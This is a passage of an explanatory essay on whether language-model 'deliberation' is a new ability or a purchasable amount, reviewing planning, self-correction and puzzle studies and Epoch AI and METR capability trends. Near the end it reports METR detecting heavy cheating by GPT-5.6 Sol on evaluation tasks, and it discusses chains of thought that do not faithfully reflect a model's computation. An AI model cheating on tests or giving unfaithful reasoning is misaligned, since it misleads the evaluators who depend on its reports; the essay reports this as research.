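So far, deliberation looks like an amount. More of it takes more computation and brings diminishing returns, and each job has a best level. But a model also has to be able to use the extra steps. Snell and colleagues found that prompting an ordinary model to correct its own mistakes was largely ineffective on reasoning problems, so they had to train their model on sequences of wrong answers followed by a right one. Even then, the model turned about 38 percent of the correct answers it revised into wrong ones, so they needed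 a vote or a second network to choose among the revisions.

The instruction for the highest setting of DeepSeek V4, a 2026 model, begins "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted". Raschka points out that pasting that sentence into a prompt for another model would not have the same effect, because DeepSeek trained V4 for this setting with more room to reason and a smaller penalty for length.

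In the formula for o1's chart, the effort setting changes *C*, and training changes *b*, the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in *C*. If *b* is close to zero, a model gains almost nothing by writing more. On this view, the change in 2024 was a large increase in *b*.

That is the best argument that something discrete was added, but *b* can also grow gradually. Chain-of-thought prompting had already made extra reasoning steps useful in 2022, and R1-Zero improved over thousands of training steps, with no single step responsible for the change. The change looked sudden to outsiders partly because companies release finished models, not the thousands of intermediate versions.

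### Twenty months of progress

If training added a new ability, scores on problems that need many steps should have jumped once and then returned to their usual pace of improvement. Epoch AI's estimate gives a rough size for the jump. In a separate analysis of how far reasoning models can scale, Epoch AI put the growth in training computation at about fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes log 10 / log 4, or about 1.7 years, and a hundredfold increase, the top of Epoch AI's range, takes about 3.3 years. Both are well below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity, although 20 months of progress in one release would still feel abrupt to users. The conversion applies only to the benchmarks that Epoch AI used, and it measures years of growth in computation, which may not match years of progress in what people do with the models.

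If deliberation is an amount, there is no reason to expect a jump when it first appears, but it can grow very quickly. A company can let a model write a hundred times as many tokens by changing a limit, whereas a training run a hundred times larger may need years of new data centres. Reasoning training also started small. Epoch AI noted that if the computation used for it kept growing tenfold every few months, as it had between o1 and its successor o3, it would catch up with the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. After that, it could grow only about as fast as they did. Progress would be unusually fast for a while and then slow down, which could look like a jump to anyone comparing only the start and the end.

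The two views also differ on when models become useful for different jobs. If deliberation is a new ability, it should help with many kinds of work at about the same time, including work where nobody minds the cost. If it is an amount that people buy by the token, each job becomes worth giving to a model once a good enough answer costs less than the job is worth. A bookkeeper might pay 95 cents to have a model find an error in her annual accounts, but wait until the price is much lower before having it check a single receipt.

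## How did critics restate the gap once models could deliberate?

By the end of 2024, o1 was writing thousands of tokens before it answered, so critics could no longer say that language models never deliberated. They argued instead that the deliberation failed on long problems, that models could not find their own mistakes, or that the written steps were not reasoning at all.

### Blocks that crave each other

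Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, held a precise version of the earlier view that language models lacked System 2 deliberation. He thought they worked by approximate retrieval, producing something close to what they had seen in training, which could be enough for System 1 tasks but not for planning. His group released *PlanBench* (2022) to measure progress in planning and reasoning.

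Its best-known problems come from Blocksworld, where the solver has to restack a few blocks into a given arrangement, moving one at a time. Mystery Blocksworld disguises the same problems with different words, so that blocks "crave" each other and the moves have names like "feast" and "succumb". A solver that works from the stated rules should do equally well on both versions.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) compared ordinary language models with o1-preview, a large reasoning model (LRM) released a week earlier. The best ordinary model solved 62.6 percent of 600 plain problems with three to five blocks, but no ordinary model reached 5 percent on the disguised ones. GPT-4 reached 10 percent even when the prompt explained how to translate the strange words back. o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of the plain problems and 52.8 percent of the disguised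 ones.

The researchers called this a "quantum improvement" and described o1 as an approximate reasoner. They then tested o1-preview on 110 harder problems that needed at least 20 steps, and it solved 23.6 percent. When they changed 100 problems so that no plan could work, the model recognised this in 27 cases and gave a complete but impossible plan in 54. Running o1-preview cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with 65 cents for GPT-4o, while a conventional planning program solved all 600 original problems in about a quarter of a second each. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), the group's fuller evaluation, found a similar gap in a second kind of problem, with 94 percent solved when the wording was plain and 52 percent when it was disguised.

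Later models did much better. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new tasks modelled on an international planning competition, including Blocksworld problems with hundreds of blocks. The models could not use tools, and a program checked every plan.

| Solver | Plain tasks solved, of 360 | Disguised tasks solved, of 360 |
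|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a planner that won a 2023 competition track | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1, a capable model without reasoning training, solved none of the tasks that had been disguised by replacing every name with a random string, so Kambhampati's group seems to have been right about ordinary language models. Their claim no longer holds for reasoning models. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes recognised a familiar puzzle from its structure despite the disguise, which may have helped it. But it never recognised four of the eight kinds of task, and on those it solved only seven fewer tasks in total when they were disguised. Conventional planners still need far less computing power and are still well ahead at finding the shortest plan.

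Smaller models show a more uneven pattern. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on eight kinds of planning question. They compared several statistical models of the results, and the one that gave the best balance of fit and simplicity was

*p*(correct) = *σ*(*θ*₁ − *b*₁) × *σ*(*θ*₂ − *b*₂)

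where each *θ* is one of the model's abilities, each *b* is how much of that ability the question demands, and *σ* converts the difference into a probability. Because the two probabilities multiply, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other, as with the bookkeeper's program and its five abilities. One ability is roughly to follow individual moves, and it improved with larger models and longer reasoning. The other is to work out which situations are reachable at all and what every successful plan must pass through. It hardly improved. For these models, deliberation strengthened one necessary ability and left another weak.

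### Looking over the answer again

A person who deliberates can reread an answer and notice that it is wrong. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether the models of that year could do the same. They had each model answer a question, review its answer for problems and then answer again. On a sample of GSM8K problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 after one review and 89.0 after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on commonsense questions fell further, from 75.8 to 38.1 percent after one review, probably because the wrong options tend to look relevant.

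Earlier papers had reported that models did better when they reviewed their answers, but the researchers had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5 percent. GPT-4 could fix some mistakes, but without the correct answers it could not tell which of its own to leave alone.

Later work supported the "yet" in the title. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes methods that train models to correct themselves, and R1-Zero had learned to backtrack without being specifically trained to do so. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with five newer models and found that reviewing now helped on every benchmark, on average across the models.

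Self-review helped most with logic puzzles in which the model has to find values that make a formula true, which are hard to find but easy to check. One Mistral model's score rose from 34.6 to 65.0 percent, and no model changed more than 2.1 percent of its answers from right to wrong. Expert-level exam questions have no such easy check. On those, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6 percent of its answers but changed 9.3 percent from right to wrong, so it gained almost nothing. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99 percent of turns and did slightly worse as a result. The old finding that self-review does not improve answers still seems to apply where a model has no good way to check them.

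### Five small kiwis

If a model works out its answers, changing the numbers in a school maths problem should make little difference. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models tested did better on the original questions than on the typical variant, perhaps because their training data included some of the originals. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o.

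The researchers also added details that sound relevant but are not. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model tested, significantly for o1-preview and by more than 65 percent for the worst affected.

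Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were reproducing solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning, which they defined as using logical steps to reach a novel goal. They wrote that a schoolchild who understood the maths would not be so inconsistent, but they did not test any children. In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke argues that anyone who calls AI reasoning fake should at least compare it with human reasoning, because people also rely on templates and get distracted by irrelevant details.

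Like the bat-and-ball problem, the kiwi problem has a tempting wrong answer. School problems rarely contain numbers that should be ignored, so a pupil might subtract the five kiwis too. But o1-mini had time to reconsider and did not use it well. This weakness would matter to a bookkeeper, whatever one calls it, because invoices are full of figures that don't affect the total.

### Eight disks

Apple's next study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), attracted more attention. It used four puzzles that could be made harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

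"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its extended thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has no reasoning training. On easy puzzles, the versions without long reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on medium puzzles, and all the models failed on hard ones.

With thinking on, Claude was nearly perfect at five disks, but with eight or more, hardly any solution in its reasoning was correct. The reasoning models also began to write less as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which they failed, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt did not help.

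Critics of the study objected that the models ran out of space to write down the moves, and that even a tiny chance of error per move becomes serious over hundreds of moves. Arithmetic can test both claims. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) raised both objections in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* and estimated that each move takes about eight tokens. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

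| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens needed to list them | Chance of no error, 99% accuracy per move | Chance of no error, 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 250 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,000 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 8,200 | Under 0.01% | 36% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 65,500 | Under 0.01% | 0.03% |

The token limit matters only at about 13 disks, or a little earlier once reasoning takes up tokens, so it cannot explain failures at eight. Accumulated errors explain more of the failures, but not all of them. To be nearly perfect at five disks, a model needs around 99.9 percent accuracy per move, which should still give it a good chance at eight. Its accuracy per move must therefore have fallen as the puzzle grew. Shojaee and colleagues saw something like this when Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

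Another objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without anyone being left with the wrong company. Six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat for three, so a model should not be faulted for failing those versions. Alex Lawsen's *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, concluded that the study had failed to separate "reasoning from typing". The objection is right about the larger puzzles, but Claude also failed with three pairs, a version that takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that River Crossing was rarer in the training data than the Tower of Hanoi, which would fit the idea that models depend on familiar examples.

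Khan and colleagues also let models write and run programs. OpenAI's o4-mini had called some solvable River Crossing puzzles "logically impossible" when it had to work in text alone. With a programming tool, it tested its first plan for 20 pairs and a boat that held four, found that it failed, and switched to one that worked. GPT-4o had the same tool but submitted a faulty plan without detecting the error. These are only a few conversations, but they suggest that deliberation and tools help most together.

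Sébastien Bubeck, who found in 2023 that GPT-4 lacked slow thinking and now works at OpenAI, dismisses the Apple results. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, he attributes them to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete and says that models from GPT-5.5 onward do not have the problem. He gave no new measurements to support this, but Corrêa and colleagues provide some. In their tests, GPT-5 wrote a valid 1,729-step plan without tools, nearly seven times the length of the eight-disk solution. The collapse was real for the models that Apple tested, but it was not a fixed limit on reasoning models.

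### New puzzles for o3

François Chollet designed his grid puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, so that practice would help as little as possible. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7 percent of a set that ARC Prize had kept private, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation. GPT-4o had solved about 5 percent. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models could not. But he did not consider it AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles, and he expected it to score below 30 percent on a harder version of the test.

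When ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, the released version of o3 scored about 3 percent, but in February 2026 Google reported 84.6 percent for Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC-AGI-3, also from 2026, replaces the grids with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover.

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, studied how models solve visual analogy puzzles. According to Quanta Magazine, she found that reasoning models could do very well by using surface-level shortcuts. A high score may therefore overstate how well a model has learned the rules behind the puzzles, which is close to Chollet's original complaint about benchmarks.

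### "Mumblings"

Kambhampati's latest criticism concerns the text that models write before answering, not their scores. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) accept that models do better when they write this text, which Kambhampati has called "mumblings". But they deny that anyone can rely on it to lead logically to the answer or to show how the model reached it.

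Their main evidence comes from experiments with mazes. They trained transformers on examples that each contained a maze, a record of a standard search procedure exploring it, and the resulting path. Because the procedure is exact, a program could check the records that the trained models wrote. The validity of a record was only loosely related to whether the path was correct.

Researchers also trained models on mazes paired with records from other mazes. These models found correct paths at least about as often as models trained on the correct records. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records, so consistency may have mattered more than meaning. Reinforcement learning improved the paths further but did not necessarily make the records more valid. In a similar experiment with question answering, models trained on incorrect steps and correct answers did better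 than models trained on correct steps.

Quanta Magazine describes two more findings that support the same conclusion. Researchers at New York University showed in 2024 that strings of dots could sometimes replace a readable chain of thought. In 2025, a team from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley found that 30 to 60 percent of the steps that open reasoning models wrote on maths problems had minimal effect on the answer.

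These results do not necessarily conflict with those of He and colleagues, who erased models' working and saw accuracy collapse, because the two sets of experiments measure different things. The maze experiment shows that a model can learn a task without a meaningful record, but not that a model which has learned to use its working can do without it. A path through a maze is also a list of steps, so the model may do much of the work while writing the answer. And if up to 60 percent of the steps in a chain hardly matter, at least 40 percent do, and people's rough work also contains many wasted lines.

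Kambhampati and colleagues speculate that the text works as an addition to the prompt. If *T* is the task and *A* is the added text, a useful *A* is one for which

*p*(model solves *T*, given *T* + *A*) > *p*(model solves *T*, given *T* alone)

This inequality doesn't require *A* to make sense to a person, but it would also hold if *A* were a flawless proof, so it describes the benefit without explaining it. Part of the explanation is that, on problems with enough dependent steps, the text has to contain intermediate results. These could still be in a form that people misread, so the text may be necessary to the computation without being a faithful account of it.

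Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, and Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, doubts that it encourages faithful chains of thought. In one of the Arizona group's studies, people who could not check an answer themselves were more likely to accept a wrong one when they also saw the model's reasoning or a summary of it. The group recommends checking the solution itself rather than judging it by the reasoning. It makes an exception for requests that a model sends to other programs, since those have to make sense outside the model.

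The paper Goedecke was answering, also from Arizona State, called chain-of-thought reasoning a possible "mirage". Its experiments used a tiny model, with about 600,000 parameters, trained to apply operations such as moving each letter one place along the alphabet. The model did badly on combinations of operations it had not practised, and on chains slightly longer than those in training. Goedecke thinks these results are weak evidence about large models. He also argues that following a fixed procedure is computation, while reasoning means choosing between approaches and changing course. By his definition, the Tower of Hanoi hardly tests reasoning once the solver has the procedure. Users may still want a model that can follow a procedure reliably, whether or not that counts as reasoning.

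Mitchell takes a position between Kambhampati and Bubeck. She says that reasoning models work better than ordinary ones, but that the text they generate does not necessarily reflect what happens inside them, and that much of that text can be removed. She compares them to AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein shapes, which is useful although nobody can follow how it gets its results. But she thinks that to trust a model, people need it to give right answers for the right reasons, especially when they cannot easily check its output.

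### The mathematics of 2026

Open problems in mathematics test the claim that models only recombine familiar solutions, because nobody has solved them yet. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the model had reached the result by reasoning, without a proof-checking program, although OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the model's chain of thought.

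By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. It says that if such a rule passes a certain test based on its derivatives, another rule of the same kind can undo it. A single rule that passes the test but sends two different lists to the same result refutes the conjecture. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but unlikely to have been found by brute force. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, followed in November and was also made with AI.

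These results meet the demand for novelty in Mirzadeh and colleagues' definition of reasoning. They also make it very hard to argue that reasoning models collapse on any sufficiently long or unfamiliar problem. Kambhampati does not dispute the achievement in the unit distance problem and says "we are in wondrous times". He thinks the models succeed because solutions in mathematics and programming can be verified, so developers can train models on huge numbers of checked solutions, which the models learn to stitch together. Even if he is right, stitching is no longer much of a limitation in mathematics if it can settle problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. His explanation leaves open how well the same models do where nobody can check the result.

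### Did the critics move the target?

Some critics partly restated the gap. Kambhampati's group had said that language models could not plan. After o1 did well on their original problems, they put more weight on longer plans, cost and guarantees of correctness. But they had been using the disguised problems before o1 existed, and they had always meant to extend the benchmark. Their account of what reasoning models do has changed more. In 2024 they called o1 an approximate reasoner, but Kambhampati now places such models between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching.

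Chollet changed his test twice but kept his definition of intelligence. The test measures how efficiently a system learns something new, so it has to change once developers have practised on it. Marcus and Bengio had asked for much more than serial steps from the start, including causal understanding and good performance in unfamiliar conditions. So critics who point to models' trouble with irrelevant details about kiwis or with unfamiliar puzzles are repeating a complaint from before 2020. People who had used "System 2" to mean only step-by-step work have a weaker argument, because models now do that.

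| Claim | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Language models cannot plan (Valmeekam and colleagues) | Blocksworld, in plain and disguised words | Held for ordinary models; reasoning models overtook it |
| Models cannot correct their own reasoning without help (Huang and colleagues, 2023) | Answer, review, answer again | Held in 2023; newer models gain, mostly where answers are easy to check |
| Models reproduce familiar solution steps (Mirzadeh and colleagues) | New numbers and irrelevant details | New numbers hardly affected GPT-4o; irrelevant details misled even o1-preview |
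| Reasoning collapses beyond a certain difficulty (Shojaee and colleagues) | Puzzles of increasing size | Held for the models tested; later models write much longer correct plans |
| A high score need not mean a model can learn new tasks (Chollet) | New versions of ARC-AGI | The second version exposed a large gap, which models mostly closed within a year |
| The written steps are not reliable reasoning (Kambhampati and colleagues) | Training on swapped or incorrect steps | Held for small tasks; unsettled for the largest models, whose full chains are secret |

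The critics' claims about the models of the time held up better than their claims that a weakness was permanent. One of their practical recommendations has also held up. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues advised pairing a language model with a separate program that checks each proposed plan and sends back the faulty ones. An ordinary model in such a loop had already solved 82 percent of a set of Blocksworld problems. Kambhampati and Mitchell both say that today's best systems succeed partly because ordinary software guides them and checks their work, as when a coding agent runs the tests after every change.

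## Did capability scores jump when reasoning models arrived?

OpenAI released the first publicly available reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. If deliberation was the last ability that language models lacked, benchmark scores should have jumped around then, not just started to rise faster.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for such a change in four measures. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Another comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and times skilled people on software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model is expected to complete with 50 percent probability.

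Epoch AI built the third measure from several maths benchmarks. Models had taken different tests, so it estimated an ability *θ* for each model from

*p*(correct) = *σ*(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

*b* is a question's difficulty, as in the formula for planning questions. The added term, *a*, is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The fourth measure applies the same approach to WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

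### Eight curves

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, where *y* is the score and *t* is time. For time horizons, *y* is the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means a constant doubling time.

| Curve | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | *a* + *bt* | A constant pace |
| Two separate lines | One for reasoning models, one for the rest | A jump, a change of pace, or both |
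| A line with at most one bend | Software decides whether and where to bend it | The pace changes on one date or never |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | The pace rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | The pace rises at a rate that depends on *p* |
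| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | The pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | The score becomes infinite on a certain date |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. For the Capabilities Index, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and checked how far off the curve's predictions were over the following six months. It then added one more model and repeated the process until the data ran out.

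Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on every measure except WeirdML. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. The broad result was the same whether Epoch AI counted only record-setting models, all the main releases from three leading companies, or the best score available on each day.

This is better evidence for an acceleration than for a jump. On any single measure, several of the other accelerating curves, which rise smoothly without a jump, also predicted well. The two-line version also has an advantage because it uses extra information about which models are reasoning models.

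A single straight line best predicted scores on WeirdML, where models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such limits. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

The three measures on which progress sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Companies were trying to improve their models at both, and both consist largely of verifiable tasks, which suit reinforcement learning. Epoch AI therefore warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

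METR has since given models some less verifiable tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are still weak at such work, but we can't tell whether progress on it sped up in 2024 without scores from earlier models.

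### A year's progress in twelve weeks

Epoch AI revisited the Capabilities Index with data from September 2026. It found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since o1-mini, while the best non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The scale is arbitrary, since Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places other models relative to them.

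Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score, 130.0, when it came out in June 2024. Twelve weeks later, o1-mini scored 136.6. At 6 points a year, that 6.6-point gain would have taken 1.1 years. The 90 percent interval for o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0, so the gain could equal six to sixteen months of progress at that rate. Subtracting the twelve weeks that passed gives a central estimate of about ten months for the jump. AI Impacts counts only jumps of more than ten years as discontinuities.

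A comparison of two models depends a lot on which two are chosen. Epoch AI's trend lines average over more models, and on the day o1-mini came out the lines were 4.7 points apart, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. But the full version of o1 followed in December and scored 142.7. Treating everything from June to December as one step gives a gain of 12.7 points in six months, or about two years of progress at the old rate. That is similar to the 20 months implied by Epoch AI's earlier estimate, which was based on training computation.

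Pairs of closely related models give a cleaner comparison than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini do. The table gives 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| Pair | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1, December 2024 and January 2025 | 133.1 (128.6–135.6) | 139.7 (137.3–140.8) | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct and Thinking, both July 2025 | 139.0 (135.4–141.0) | 144.8 (142.7–147.6) | 5.7 |
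| Kimi K2 and K2 Thinking, July and November 2025 | 140.6 (137.4–142.4) | 146.1 (143.6–147.5) | 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking, December 2024 and January 2025 | 135.2 (124.3–136.9) | 136.2 (131.1–139.1) | 1.0 |

The intervals don't overlap in the first three pairs, so those differences are probably real. Google's pair may not differ. Moonshot had four months to make other improvements to Kimi K2, which could account for some of its gain. Still, three developers gained about six points each, which is a year of progress at the old rate and five months at the new one.

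The faster pace has mattered more than the jump. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, almost 26 points above o1-mini after 21 months. At the old rate, the gain over that time would have been about 10 points. (Newer models have since overtaken it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, puts those two at the top of the index.)

### A bend in April

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to December 2025, fitted two connected lines to the scores of models that had set a new record on the index over four years. It did not sort the models by type. The lines fit best when they met on 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview. Progress rose from 8.3 points a year before that date to 15.5 after it.

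The date of the bend is uncertain, but its 90 percent interval, from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ends before the release of o1-preview, so the speed-up appears to have begun before reasoning models arrived. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out between the bend and o1-preview and belong to the faster trend, although neither was trained to write long chains of thought.

However, the method makes an early date likely. It fits two lines that have to meet, so if scores jump in September and then rise faster, the bend has to come before the jump. Epoch AI's separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models were 4.7 points apart when o1-mini came out in September 2024, and the gap was growing by about 8 points a year. Extended backwards, the reasoning line meets the other about seven months earlier, in February 2024. So the method would probably put the bend around the spring of 2024 even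 if nothing had changed until September.

The individual scores give a stronger reason to doubt that reasoning models caused the whole acceleration. The best score of any model without long reasoning rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11.1 points over the next twelve months, up to GPT-4.5. The old rate of 6 points a year is therefore an average of one year with almost no progress and one with progress nearly as fast as the reasoning models' 14 points a year.

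o1-mini's gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet equals about seven months of progress at 11 points a year, or thirteen months at 6 points a year. Some of the flat year may be measurement error, because GPT-4's interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1. But models without long reasoning also kept improving afterwards. At 6 points a year, they would have reached about 138 by July 2025, when Kimi K2, one of these models, scored 140.6.

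One possible explanation is that GPT-4 was so far ahead that other companies needed a year to catch up, and the record score began rising again once they did. Developers were also using better training data, including more data about software. Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks may also have helped before models wrote long chains of thought. Some observers suspected that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at programming for its time, had benefited from such training.

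Epoch AI acknowledges that its two groups differ in more than one way. Within a few months, developers increased reinforcement learning, spent more computation on answering, and had models write out long reasoning. Trend lines can't separate the effects of these changes. The close pairs are somewhat more informative, and suggest that the changes together raised scores by around six points when a developer added them to an existing model.

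### From minutes to a working week

METR's time horizons show even less of a jump at o1. These are its original estimates, as collected by Epoch AI:

| Model | Released | Long reasoning? | Time horizon in minutes, with interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | No | 9 (4–16) |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | No | 6 (3–13) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 19 (9–34) |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Yes | 22 (12–41) |
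| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | No | 30 (14–59) |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 39 (18–84) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | No | 18 (9–34) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Yes | 27 (13–51) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Yes | 56 (29–93) |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 91 (46–163) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the largest jump in time horizon of 2024, more than doubling the previous record without long reasoning. Its October update had a longer estimated horizon than o1-preview. R1's horizon was about 1.5 times that of DeepSeek-V3. Horizons had doubled every seven months on average since 2019, and at that rate such an increase takes about four months. On the Capabilities Index, the gap between the same two models equaled more than a year of progress at the index's old rate.

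These comparisons are uncertain, but less so than the wide intervals imply. Much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks METR happened to include, and every model was tested on largely the same ones.

Horizons did start to grow faster. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks. They doubled every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, every 131 days for models released since 2023 (with an interval of 107 to 161), and every 89 days for those released since 2024. The old tasks had given 165 and 109 days for the two later periods, so some of the increase in pace came from the new tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, as of October 2026.

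The date of the change depends on how one divides the years. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the horizon's doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, which puts most of the acceleration after o1. He had thought much larger reinforcement-learning runs might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5's was 2 hours and 17 minutes. He concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps.

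The scale may have exaggerated progress in 2024. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the growth in 2024 was within that lower range.

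But horizons kept growing quickly after they left it. METR's newer estimates rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling about every 113 days. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks changed the doubling times by less than 10 percent. But the horizons themselves could all be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times are off by as much as one person typically differs from another.

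By 2026, the best models could do nearly everything in METR's set of tasks, and their horizons became very hard to estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Cheating also made time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested. R&D World reports that Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Excluding the attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

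In November 2026, METR published results from a new set of much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Earlier that year, the essay *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of computing spending. At the reported doubling rate, that slowdown had not yet begun.

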